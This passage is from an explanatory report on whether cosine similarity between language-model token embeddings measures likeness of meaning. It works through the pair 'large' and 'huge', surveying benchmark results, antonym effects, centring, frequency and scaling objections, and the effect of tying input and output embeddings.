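To see what is in the right tail, Guha found the nearest neighbour of every token and then counted how often each token was the nearest neighbour of another. Some tokens were the nearest neighbour of many others, typically ten or more. These groups consist of capitalised and inflected forms such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and they make up much of the tail.

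Related but different words are less similar. "Cat" and "dog" have a higher cosine similarity than an unrelated pair, but a much lower one than two forms of "cat". Guha suggests that each embedding leans towards a direction that they share, such as one for "animal", and is otherwise independent of the other, as in the earlier example of a shared "big size" direction. Guha calls this account speculative, and no test in the paper distinguishes it from a weak direct similarity between the two embeddings.

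It makes sense that forms of the same word have such similar embeddings. "Neutrino" and "neutrinos" appear in the same documents, and nearly everything a model learns about one applies to the other. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* compared the embeddings of Pythia 12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, after 20,000 training steps with those at the end of training, after 142,000, and listed the pairs that had moved together the most. Almost all were technical nouns and their plurals, such as "qubit" and "qubits" or "fermion" and "fermions". These pairs moved together much further than any pair moved apart. The list also includes "tumours" and "tumors", which are almost perfect synonyms.

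So the embedding matrix can put synonyms very close together when two tokens really are interchangeable. "Large" and "huge" aren't, given their different collocations.

A model's vocabulary usually has entries for "larger" and "largest", as well as capitalised and unspaced forms of "large". If "large" follows the general pattern, several of these variants are closer to it than any other word is. Removing them and checking where "huge" ranks among the remaining words is therefore more informative than checking whether "huge" is the nearest neighbour of "large".

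The same crowding affects the king and queen example. Guha did the arithmetic with input embeddings and listed the 40 tokens nearest to the result, leaving out any that contained "king", "woman" or "women". Both "queen" and "girl" were on the list, but "queen" wasn't first. In a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens or more, the top 40 is at most the top 0.13 percent, so the arithmetic lands in the right region but isn't precise enough to pick out the right word. Guha attributes this to vector addition and subtraction being an imprecise way to move along directions of meaning.

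### Scores on word-similarity benchmarks

A few examples of neighbours can mislead, so it is better to test many pairs. The usual method is to compute the cosine for every pair on a list that people have rated for similarity, such as SimLex-999, and then the rank correlation between the cosines and the ratings. Only the order of the pairs affects this correlation, so a model whose cosines for different words all lie below 0.3 can score as well as one whose cosines run up to 0.9.

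Few studies apply this method to the raw input embeddings of decoder-only models, which predict each token from the text before it. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* is the most useful. It covers Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, which both have separate input and output embeddings. It excludes words that the tokeniser splits, leaving 983 SimLex-999 pairs for a comparison with GloVe, a 2014 set of word vectors built from counts of which words occur together. Its main distance measure compares the rank order of the two vectors' coordinates, but cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the vectors, gave almost identical results.

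The study shows the SimLex-999 result as a curve over training and doesn't give a final number. The curve gets close to its final level within 10,000 steps, about 7 percent of training. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that embeddings learn the simplest next-token statistics first. Output embeddings and OLMo's embeddings behave similarly.

The study used WordSim-353, which other researchers had divided into a part for similarity, with pairs like "car" and "truck", and a part for relatedness, with pairs like "car" and "road". On the similarity part, the correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for Pythia's input embeddings and 0.59 for GloVe's vectors. On the relatedness part, it was 0.21 for Pythia and 0.50 for GloVe.

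This is probably the best single piece of evidence that training does what the distributional argument predicts. A 12-billion-parameter language model could process word meaning entirely in its later layers, yet its input embeddings rank words by similarity almost as well as GloVe, a method designed to produce word vectors. They are also much less sensitive to mere association, probably because GloVe learns directly from "car" and "road" occurring near each other, whereas a next-token model's embedding of "car" depends mainly on what follows "car", and different words follow "road". The evidence is narrow, since the numbers come from one model and one rather small benchmark.

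SimLex-999 is a harder test because it gives low scores to opposites and to words that are only associated. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports scores of 0.37 to 0.48 for older word vectors, although word2vec reaches 0.70 on WordSim-353. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Okumura, 2024) gives SimLex-999 scores for the raw input embeddings of two transformers. RoBERTa-base learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, and BART-large learns by restoring damaged text. With cosines, RoBERTa scores 0.18 and BART 0.22. With dot products, which also depend on vector length, they score 0.27 and 0.29.

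| Vectors | Benchmark | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B input embeddings | WordSim-353, similarity part | 0.56 |
| GloVe | WordSim-353, similarity part | 0.59 |
| Pythia 12B input embeddings | WordSim-353, relatedness part | 0.21 |
| GloVe | WordSim-353, relatedness part | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa-base input embeddings | SimLex-999 | 0.18 (cosine), 0.27 (dot product) |
| BART-large input embeddings | SimLex-999 | 0.22 (cosine), 0.29 (dot product) |
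| Older word vectors | SimLex-999 | 0.37 to 0.48 |

The upper and lower rows come from different benchmarks, and neither RoBERTa nor BART is a next-token model of the kind this question is about, so the rows don't contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues also kept words that the tokeniser splits and represented each by the sum of its fragments' embeddings, which probably lowers the scores.

Their other results suggest that the weakness isn't limited to SimLex-999. The two models' dot products score only 0.15 to 0.16 on a classic list of 65 noun pairs and 0.12 to 0.13 on a list of 3,500 verb pairs. Most neighbours of "everlasting", a rare token in BART's vocabulary, were unrelated to it in meaning. "Large" and "huge" are much more common, so their embeddings should reflect meaning better.

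All these scores measure only the embedding table, and the whole network can work out more than the table contains. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), for instance, the representations that a large model forms in context score 0.705 on SimLex-999 when compared by cosine similarity.

### Word vectors that aren't input embeddings

Some published results are much worse and easy to misinterpret. *Word Embeddings Revisited* (Freestone and Karmaker Santu, 2024) compared the vectors of about 80,000 words from the dictionary database WordNet in six models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It used BATS, a collection of related word pairs. Pairs that were forms of the same word were clearly different from random pairs in every model, but in Llama 2, pairs with related meanings were hard to tell from random ones.

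They also tested analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", counting an answer as correct only if the right word ranked first. With the basic method of adding and subtracting vectors, Llama 2 got 23 percent right for inflections such as plurals, but only 2.3 percent for a category that includes synonyms and opposites.

These vectors are probably final hidden states rather than input embeddings, so the results aren't strong evidence against the idea that the embedding table encodes meaning. Freestone and Karmaker Santu don't explain how they extracted the vectors. In a follow-up, *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) fed each word to the model on its own and took the final hidden state, and their analogy scores for Llama 2 match the earlier ones. Word2vec and GloVe get 32 and 35 percent of the analogies right there, against about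 5 percent for Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo. The comparison slightly favours the older vectors, because their vocabularies cover only 50,000 to 60,000 of the words, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from.

The final hidden state is an odd choice for measuring a word's meaning, because the model uses it to score the next token. After "large" on its own, it should mostly reflect which tokens could follow "large", though the similarity in meaning between "large" and "huge" may still influence it.

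### Why opposites come out close

A good correlation with human ratings doesn't guarantee that a model separates synonyms from opposites. The embeddings of opposites such as "large" and "small" don't seem to point in opposite directions, which would give a cosine near −1. Luisto found that most cosines were positive in almost all of the 13 models, and remarked that values near −1 appear to be unheard of.

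As with "tiny" and "huge", the reason is that opposites appear in similar contexts. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) point out in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* that one can often replace a word with its antonym as easily as with its synonym.

In some contexts, "small" is a better substitute for "large" than "huge" is. English speakers say "a relatively large share" and "a relatively small share", but seldom "a relatively huge share". They ask whether something is large enough or small enough, but hardly ever whether it is huge enough. "Large" and "small" are also common, neutral words for the two ends of the scale, while "huge" is emphatic and less frequent. On the distributional account, it wouldn't be surprising if "large" were closer to "small" than to "huge" in some models.

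Older word vectors have the same difficulty. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) gives the example of GloVe, where the words nearest to "small" include both synonyms and words related to it in other ways.

*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) measured the cosine similarity of 231 antonym pairs in the input embeddings of 11 transformers, nine of them encoders like BERT and the other two GPT-2 small and medium. It sorted each model's whole-word tokens into 40 clusters. Antonyms in the same cluster had cosines of 0.65 to 0.75, and those in different clusters had cosines of 0.40 to 0.50. For comparison, the average over all pairs was 0.27 in GPT-2 small and 0.42 in BERT base.

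The gap between the two groups of antonyms isn't very informative, because the clustering groups vectors that are close, so pairs within a cluster are bound to have higher cosines. It is more informative that antonyms in the same cluster have cosines far above the average for all pairs. Korun gives the ranges for all 11 models together, so they don't show exactly where GPT-2's antonyms lie. Korun also didn't measure synonyms, so it's unclear whether they are any closer than antonyms in the same cluster.

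A model can tell opposites apart even when their embeddings have a high cosine. Suppose the vectors for "hot" and "cold" were identical except along one "temperature" direction, where they had opposite signs. If that direction accounted for a share *s* of each vector's squared length, their cosine would be 1 − 2*s*, so a cosine of 0.7 would need *s* to be only 0.15. A layer whose weights point along the temperature direction would then get opposite inputs from the two words, even though their cosine would make them look like near-synonyms.

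*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) compared synonym and antonym pairs from WordNet. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, cosine similarity at the embedding layer differed only modestly between the two kinds of pair, and the difference collapsed in later layers. Synonyms and antonyms are therefore hard to tell apart by cosine similarity alone in that model.

Diera and Scherp also tried a more sensitive method. They put each pair into short neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", averaged the vectors over the sentence at each layer, and trained a simple linear classifier to tell which relation the pair had. Guessing among the five options would be right 20 percent of the time. At the best layer, the classifier recognised 98 percent of the antonyms and 74 percent of the synonyms in Llama 3.1 8B. The corresponding figures were 73 and 54 percent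 in GPT-2, and 68 and 49 percent in Pythia-70M.

Antonyms were the easiest relation to identify and synonyms the hardest in all three models. Some of the accuracy on antonyms may come from spelling, since many of WordNet's antonym pairs differ only by a prefix like "un-". The classifier also used hidden states from after the model had processed both words together, so the results provide little evidence about the embedding table. But they show that vectors can contain information about opposites that their cosines hardly reflect.

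Words in lists of antonyms may differ from words in lists of synonyms, for example in how common they are, so comparing the two needs careful controls. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (2026) controls for this by randomly re-pairing the words within each list. It counts a difference between the real antonyms and synonyms only if it is bigger than the difference between the shuffled lists. The paper also notes that "big" and "small" make a better pair of opposites than "huge" and "small", although a list of antonyms may contain both pairs. Tests with size words should therefore pair "huge" with "tiny", as the SimLex-999 controls do, and "large" with "small".

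### "Large" and "huge" themselves

None of these studies reports a cosine for "large" and "huge" in a named model, or a list of nearest neighbours for either word. The benchmark scores don't determine the cosine either, because a correlation of 0.56 over a whole list is compatible with almost any value for a single pair. The ratings imply only that this pair should rank near the top.

The cosine similarity between "large" and "huge" in an open-weight model takes only a few lines of code to compute, but it is harder to interpret. For example, a hypothetical cosine of 0.40 in the small GPT-2 would be only 2.4 standard deviations above the model's average. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, about 380 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would be at least that close to "large". In Llama 3.1 8B, the same cosine would be seven times Guha's threshold.

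It is safer to report the rank of " huge" when the vocabulary is sorted by cosine similarity with " large", leaving out the forms of "large" itself. The ranks of " big" and of the controls " small", " tiny" and " flexible" provide a comparison. If " big" and " huge" both ranked ahead of " small", and " small" ranked well ahead of " flexible", that would be good evidence that the embeddings encode similarity of meaning. If " small" came first, the ranks would mainly reflect shared contexts.

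Only the company that owns a closed model can make these measurements, because the embedding matrix is part of the private weights. Luisto's survey lists even the number of dimensions as undisclosed for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini Ultra. The embedding services that some companies sell don't help, because their vectors aren't rows from a chatbot's embedding matrix. OpenAI's ada-002 and Google's Gecko, which did well in Freestone and Karmaker Santu's tests, are separate models built to produce vectors for search and comparison. The closest available substitute for OpenAI's closed models is GPT OSS, which the company released with open weights. Both of its versions are in Guha's high class, with thresholds of 0.23 and 0.28, but this doesn't show that the closed models are like them.

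## Can cosine similarity be trusted to measure likeness of meaning?

The cosine between two embeddings depends partly on what the words mean, but also on what all the embeddings in the model have in common, how often the two words occur, and how training happened to scale the embeddings' dimensions. The size of the cosine between "large" and "huge" is therefore hard to interpret, but its rank among the cosines of comparable pairs in the same model is much more trustworthy.

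### What every token shares

Unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity if all embeddings share a large component. Suppose every token's embedding is the sum of the same vector of length 2 and a part of its own of length 1, and that these parts are at right angles to the shared vector and to one another. The dot product of any two embeddings is then 4 and the squared length of each is 5, so every pair of tokens has a cosine of 4/5. Centring corrects this by subtracting the average embedding from each embedding. In a large vocabulary the average is almost exactly the shared vector, so only the tokens' own parts remain and the cosine falls to about 0.

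If the shared vector accounts for the same fraction *a* of every embedding's squared length, then

raw cosine = *a* + (1 − *a*) × centred cosine

In the small GPT-2, where the average cosine is 0.27, *a* is about 0.27, so a raw cosine of 0.40 becomes about 0.18 after centring. The formula also shows that centring changes the order of the pairs only because *a* differs between tokens, some of which contain more of the shared vector than others.

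The average has to come from the whole vocabulary. If we averaged only the rows for " large" and " huge" and subtracted the result, the two centred vectors would be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1 whatever the words meant.

The shared component in a real model can be nearly as large as the one in the example. In BERT, according to *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026), the shared vector has a length of 0.937, and the rest of each embedding has an average length of 1.176. From these lengths, the formula gives unrelated tokens a cosine of about 0.39, not far from the 0.44 that Luisto measured in the base version of BERT.

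One proposed cause of the uneven spread of directions is how softmax training treats rare tokens. At each position, training pushes the output embedding of every token that didn't come next away from the hidden state, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. Rare tokens get few other updates, so their embeddings tend to drift in similar directions. In a tied model, these are also the input embeddings. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) lists tying and rare-token gradients among the suggested causes, but it also argues that the uneven spread isn't purely an artefact and may help a model generalise by reducing the number of dimensions it effectively uses. Centring makes the cosines easier to interpret, but the part it removes may still be useful to the model.

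The standard remedy predates transformers and comes from *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017), which covers word2vec, GloVe and similar vectors. In these, the length of the shared vector, which is the mean of all the word vectors, was between a sixth and a half of the average word vector's length. Even without it, much of what remained lay along about 8 of the 300 dimensions. The remedy therefore subtracts the mean and then removes the directions along which the centred vectors vary most (the top principal components). The rule of thumb is to remove one component for every 100 dimensions.

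This reverses normal practice, which treats the weakest components as noise and keeps the strongest. Mu and Viswanath justify it partly by showing that the top two components track how common a word is. On SimLex-999, the procedure raised word2vec's correlation with human ratings from 0.44 to 0.45 and GloVe's from 0.41 to 0.45. Across seven benchmarks and both sets of vectors, 13 of the 14 scores rose, but the average gain was less than two points out of 100. The formula helps to explain the small gains, since a shared component changes the cosines much more than it changes their order.

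In most large models since then, the shared component is small. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives the average cosine between input embeddings in six recent models, including 0.45 in SmolLM2, which has only 135 million parameters, 0.13 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.02 in Qwen 3 32B and 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3. The length of the mean vector is of little use unless it is compared with the length of the rows. The study describes OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B as an extreme outlier because its mean vector is about 60 times as long as the next longest outside SmolLM2, but its average cosine is only 0.05, so its rows must also be very long.

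Centring doesn't solve every problem with these models, however. Guha's threshold is the mean cosine plus two standard deviations, so subtracting the mean and halving the result gives a rough standard deviation for four of the models.

| Model | Average cosine | Guha's threshold | Implied standard deviation | Same for random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
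| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.029 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.019 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.014 |

The cosines are about two to five times as spread out as those of random vectors. Subtracting the mean embedding centres the cosines near zero but leaves most of this spread, which suggests that the embeddings still vary much more along some directions than others. This is a reason to also remove a few top principal components, or to whiten the vectors, which equalises the variation in all directions.

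### A few dominant dimensions

The uneven spread is most extreme in the later layers of some transformers, where a few coordinates can determine the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution to the average cosine between tokens drawn at random from Wikipedia. In the next-to-last layer of XLNet, the average was 0.98, and one of the 768 coordinates contributed more than 99 percent of it.

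Some of these coordinates also determine which pairs look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel left the three coordinates that contributed most to the cosine in GPT-2's last layer out of the calculation, the new cosines explained only 23 percent of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting the same coordinates to zero inside the model hardly changed its predictions, so the cosine in that layer mostly measures something GPT-2 barely uses.

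To fix this, they standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the cosines closer to human similarity ratings in nearly every layer of the four models, except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary widely from token to token. Removing top components worked less reliably, because the result depended on how many they removed.

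This problem is much milder for the embedding matrix. In GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, removing the five coordinates that contributed most to the cosines barely changed the results at the embedding layer. The cosines computed without them still explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the originals. RoBERTa is an exception, because one coordinate contributed 73 percent of its average cosine at that layer. Standardising is therefore a sensible check for input embeddings and close to essential for hidden states.

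### Word frequency

"Large" is more common than "huge", and both are more common than most words in a vocabulary. Suppose each embedding has a part of length 1 that reflects meaning and one further coordinate that is positive for common words and negative for rare ones. Two unrelated common words with a frequency coordinate of 0.5 have a dot product of 0.25 and squared lengths of 1.25, so their cosine is 0.2. An unrelated common word and rare word, with coordinates of 0.5 and −0.5, have a cosine of −0.2. Centring can't remove this effect of frequency, because the frequency coordinate already averages about zero.

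*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports that, in older word vectors, words of similar frequency are closer together than their meanings warrant. Part of any closeness between "large" and "huge" could therefore come from both being common.

In hidden states, frequency distorts the cosine in another way. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes not. For each pair, they averaged BERT's last four layers to get a vector for the word in each sentence, then computed the cosine between the two vectors. The cosine tended to be lower for more common words, even when the word had the same meaning in both sentences.

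Zhou and colleagues compared the cosines with human judgments by counting a pair as "same meaning" if its cosine was above about 0.8, a threshold they had tuned on other examples. For the most frequent tenth of the examples, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54 percent of cases, but the cosine was above the threshold in only 25 percent. The effect also appeared between different words, in a second dataset where people had rated similarity from 1 to 10.

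They suggest that a common word's vectors are more spread out across its occurrences. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences and calculated the radius of the smallest ball containing all ten vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. If one word's ball grows while still just touching another word's vector, a smaller fraction of the points in the ball lie within a fixed angle of that vector, so more occurrences count as dissimilar. This geometric argument is only a two-dimensional sketch, but the correlation between radius and frequency is strong.

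It doesn't apply directly to an embedding matrix, which holds a single point for each token rather than a ball of points. It matters more in later layers, where the cosine may understate how similar two words as common as "large" and "huge" are.

The effect of frequency on cosine similarity is harder to correct than to detect. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a regression that predicted human ratings from cosines, the variance explained rose only from 44.3 to 44.6 percent. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later method that discounts the length of a common word's vector before dividing by it, which raises the cosine. This reportedly works well. For a single pair, it is simpler to compare it with other pairs of the same frequency, which doesn't require a formula for the effect.

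### When training leaves the scale of each dimension free

A more basic objection is that what the model learned may not determine the cosine. In the earlier example, rescaling one coordinate changed a cosine from 0 to 0.8 but left every prediction the same. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) worked out when training allows such rescaling in the simple linear models that recommender systems are often built on (*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*).

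In their set-up, a matrix X records which users consumed which items, and the model approximates it by XABᵀ, where A and B each have one row per item and *k* columns. The rows of B are the item embeddings. One common training objective is to minimise

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The first term is the prediction error and the second is a penalty that discourages large values. A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Let D be any diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ gives the product ADD⁻¹Bᵀ, which is ABᵀ again, so the objective doesn't change. But coordinate *i* of every item embedding is now divided by *dᵢ*, and the cosine between items b and c becomes

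Σ(bᵢcᵢ/dᵢ²) / (√Σ(bᵢ²/dᵢ²) · √Σ(cᵢ²/dᵢ²))

Training doesn't constrain the *dᵢ*, so it doesn't determine the cosine. For example, in a model with as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes the item embeddings perpendicular to one another, so each item is similar only to itself. Other choices of D produce very different similarities, yet all of them give the same predictions.

The result depends on the penalty. Suppose the objective penalises the two matrices separately, with ‖XA‖² + ‖B‖², and one dimension contributes P to the first term and Q to the second. Scaling that dimension by *d* changes its contribution to *d*²P + Q/*d*², which is smallest when the two parts are equal. This fixes the scale of every dimension. The solution can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change cosines. Steck and colleagues point out that a unique cosine still needn't be the best measure of similarity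 in meaning.

Word vectors and language models also score by dot products, so the argument may apply to them too. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training with dot products and then measuring angles. If training forces every embedding to have length 1, a rescaling with unequal factors generally breaks that constraint, so the freedom to rescale disappears. Computing a cosine after training also divides by length, but this doesn't undo a scaling that training has already produced. Bouhsine concedes that the problem is real for deep networks trained without such a constraint.

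A transformer is somewhere in between. Its normalisation layers rescale hidden states but don't force the rows of the embedding matrix to have length 1. The input and output embeddings need separate treatment.

In an untied model, the coordinates of the output embeddings can sometimes be rescaled freely. In Llama and many other models, the last normalisation step divides the hidden state by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Multiplying those factors by D and the output embeddings by D⁻¹ leaves every score unchanged. Steck and colleagues' objection therefore applies fully, and only the starting values, the optimiser and any penalty on the weights determine the scaling.

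Because of normalisation, we can't rescale input embeddings by D without changing the model's output at all. If we multiplied every input embedding by D and also scaled what each layer adds to the hidden state, the learned factors in the normalisation layers could undo the scaling of individual coordinates. But these layers also divide by the hidden state's overall size, which D changes by a different ratio for each vector, so the compensation can't be exact.

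It can come close, though. If the hidden states are random-looking and have 4,096 dimensions, doubling half of the coordinates multiplies their size by about 1.58, and this factor varies by only about 0.7 percent between vectors. The layers could correct for the constant part, and the remaining variation would barely affect them.

The cosines could still change a great deal. If " large" and " huge" had a cosine of 0.3, it would rise to 0.48 if all of their overlap lay in the doubled half, and fall to 0.12 if all of it lay in the other half. Normalisation therefore rules out arbitrary cosines in principle, but training still favours one scaling over another only weakly.

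Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may be subject to different penalties. But they didn't test any, and there is some evidence that cosines in trained language models are far from arbitrary. Pythia's input embeddings rank pairs by similarity almost as well as GloVe's. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* also found that models from the same family often place their tokens in similar directions relative to one another, even when they have different numbers of dimensions. This would be surprising if the scaling were random in each training run. Agreement between families would be stronger evidence, though, because models in a family share much of their training data and design.

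### Is an angle the right measure?

Even a well-determined cosine may be the wrong thing to measure, because the model's layers take dot products with learned weights and don't compute the angle between the embeddings of " large" and " huge".

If a layer's weights were random, with no preferred direction, the cosine of two words' embeddings **x** and **y** would be the right summary of how similarly the layer responds to them. Across many random weight vectors **w**, the correlation between **w** · **x** and **w** · **y** equals the cosine of **x** and **y**, so a cosine of 0.3 would mean that the layer's responses to the two words had a correlation of 0.3. But trained weights do have preferred directions. A layer with weight matrix W works with W**x** and W**y**, which can have a cosine near 1 or near 0 when **x** and **y** have a cosine of 0.3.

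A cosine guarantees little by itself unless it is close to 1. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 are √(2 − 1.8), or about 0.45, apart. If a weight vector of length 1 points along their difference, its responses to them would differ by about 0.45, when the strongest possible response is 1.

Switching to Euclidean distance doesn't help. Bouhsine shows that for vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice one minus the cosine, so both measures give the same neighbours. A better supplement is to multiply both embeddings by the first layer's weight matrices and compute the cosines of the results. Attention alone has several matrices, so this gives many cosines, and " large" and " huge" may be similar under some matrices and not others. Steck and colleagues suggest comparing the model's outputs instead of its embeddings, since rescaling doesn't affect the outputs.

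### A fair test for "large" and "huge"

A good test fixes the words, models and corrections in advance, because trying many combinations would eventually produce a high cosine somewhere.

1. **Use matching single tokens.** The pair is " large" and " huge" with their leading spaces, after checking that the tokeniser keeps both whole. The space matters. *One Word Is Not Enough* found that adding spaces around a word changed the scores of some commercial and open embedding models by as much as 0.2 on word-similarity benchmarks. Averaging the pieces of a split word is also risky, since two words that share a piece look alike for that reason.

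2. **Centre the embeddings, and report the raw cosine too.** The average should cover every ordinary token and leave out unused and special ones. The choice of average can matter. Luisto's mean cosine for GPT-2 is 0.27 across the vocabulary, but Timkey and van Schijndel got 0.48 for tokens drawn from running text, where common words dominate. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for each token's position, which probably contributes.) It is worth repeating the test after standardising the coordinates or removing the top components. If the conclusion depends on which correction one uses, it isn't a strong conclusion.

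3. **Rank the pair against pairs of similar frequency.** One could take the 200 whole-word tokens closest in frequency to " large" and the 200 closest to " huge", remove other forms of the two words, and compute the cosines of all the pairs between the two groups. That gives up to 40,000 comparisons, and being in the top 0.1 percent means being among the highest 40. Pythia and OLMo have public training data, so one can count the words exactly. For other models, counts from a large public corpus are a reasonable substitute. A second ranking against adjectives alone would show how much of the similarity is grammatical.

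4. **Check for hubs.** Some tokens have a high cosine with a great many others. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (2025) concludes that comparisons between a language model's vectors need a correction for this. A simple check is to rank " huge" among the neighbours of " large" and also " large" among the neighbours of " huge". If " huge" were a hub, it could rank high in the first list while " large" ranked low in the second.

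5. **Put the controls through the same steps.** The pairs are " large" with " big", " small" and " flexible", and " huge" with " tiny" and " dumb". Because these words differ in frequency, each pair should have its own frequency-matched comparison group, and the useful figure is its percentile in that group rather than its cosine.

6. **Use several models of both kinds.** Qwen 2.5 makes a neat comparison, because the 3B version is tied and the 7B version isn't. Llama 3.2 3B (tied) and Llama 3.1 8B (untied) are a similar pair. GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo add other families. In untied models, the test should cover the input and output matrices separately.

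The results could come out in several ways, and the controls are what distinguish them.

| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| " huge" and " big" are both near the top for " large", with " small" clearly lower and " flexible" about average | The matrix encodes similarity of meaning for these words |
| " small" is as close to " large" as " huge" is | The matrix groups size words, or words with similar contexts, without separating synonyms from opposites |
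| " flexible" and " dumb" are also near the top | The similarity is mostly grammatical |
| The raw cosine is high, but the pair's percentile is ordinary | The cosine reflects a shared component or word frequency |
| The percentile is ordinary, but the cosine is high after the first layer's weights | The similarity lies along a few directions that the cosine between rows underweights |
| Everything is ordinary, including " large" and " big" | The rows don't place these synonyms in similar directions, though later layers may still treat them alike |

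If results differed consistently between tied and untied models, tying would be the most obvious possible cause, although a 3B and a 7B model differ in other ways too. If results varied between models without any pattern, the free-scaling objection would look more serious, and no single model's cosine would be good evidence about language models in general. Even a consistent result across models would be evidence about only one easy pair. Running all the adjective pairs in SimLex-999 through the same steps would show whether "large" and "huge" are typical.

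## Does it matter whether a model reads and writes words with the same matrix?

It does, because training shapes a word's input embedding mainly through what follows the word, and its output embedding mainly through what precedes it. In an untied model, " large" and " huge" can therefore be close in one matrix and far apart in the other. A tied model uses one matrix for both, and that matrix usually looks more like an output matrix.

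### Two kinds of interchangeability

Two words are interchangeable as inputs if swapping one for the other doesn't change the model's predictions about the rest of the text. For example, "house" is a likely next word after both "They live in a large" and "They live in a huge". Two words are interchangeable as outputs if the model gives them the same probability in the same context, which is roughly true of "large" and "huge" after "They live in a very".

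"Large" and "huge" differ as inputs because "fan" is a likely next word after "She's a huge" but not after "She's a large". They also differ as outputs because "huge" is more likely than "large" after "absolutely", and less likely after "relatively". "Large" is also the more common word, so the two have unequal probabilities as outputs in almost every context. This difference in frequency matters much less for inputs, because once a word is in the text, its rarity has little effect on what comes next.

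Other pairs do well on one test and badly on the other. "Large numbers of" and "large numbers of" continue in the same way, but the capitalised form belongs at the start of a sentence, so one would expect "Large" and "large" to be closer as inputs than as outputs. One would expect the reverse for "a" and "an", which are both plausible after "She ate" but lead to different next words.

Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, give both ideas exact definitions. For words *u* and *v*, any surrounding text ρ and any prediction *y*:

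- interchangeable as inputs: p(*y* | ρ, *u*) = p(*y* | ρ, *v*) for every ρ and *y*
- interchangeable as outputs: p(*u* | ρ) = p(*v* | ρ) for every ρ

They call these semantic and conditional equivalence, and define looser versions in which the probabilities only have to be close. "Semantic" is a generous name, since they note that antonyms can pass too. For example, the word for a container is probably "glass" whether it is half empty or half full.

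Under Bertolotti and Cazzola's strong form of the distributional hypothesis, two words are interchangeable as inputs exactly when they are interchangeable as outputs. If that holds, tying the input and output matrices does no harm, because the same pairs should be close in both. If it fails, some pairs should be close in one matrix and far apart in the other, which a shared matrix can't achieve. Bertolotti and Cazzola advise tying only when the hypothesis holds, but they acknowledge that checking it on a real dataset may be infeasible.

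### The theorem about output embeddings

Suppose a model predicts perfectly and *u* and *v* are interchangeable as outputs. The softmax then has to give them equal scores after every text. If g is the final hidden state and o_u and o_v are the output embeddings, this means

g · (o_u − o_v) = 0 for every g

If the hidden states span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so o_u and o_v are identical. The proof also assumes that the last layer has no separate bias for each token. The spanning condition is mild, because a small random change to the hidden states would almost always satisfy it. Perfect prediction is a stronger assumption, and Wang's later theorem replaces it with a bound on the error.

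The theorem doesn't apply exactly to "large" and "huge", because their probabilities aren't equal. Bertolotti and Cazzola mention a weaker hypothesis in which the probabilities only have to be proportional, and the same algebra covers that case. If "large" were four times as likely as "huge" after every text, then g · (o_large − o_huge) would always be log 4, or about 1.39. If every hidden state had a component of 20 along some shared direction, the two output embeddings would only need to differ by 0.07 along it. Two words that differ only in frequency can therefore have very close output embeddings.

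### The theorem about input embeddings

Input embeddings are harder to analyse, because everything the network does lies between them and the prediction. Bertolotti and Cazzola assume a very simple network. It has one attention layer with no learned weights, so the vector at the gap is just a weighted average of the input embeddings in the text. They also need the output embeddings to span the space, and at least one of them to be a combination of the basis vectors whose coefficients don't add up to 1. If *u* and *v* are interchangeable as inputs, they conclude that

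‖e_u − e_v‖ ≤ 2 min_ρ max(‖X_ρ,u‖, ‖X_ρ,v‖)

Here e_u and e_v are the input embeddings, and X_ρ,u is the matrix of embeddings in the text ρ with *u* in it.

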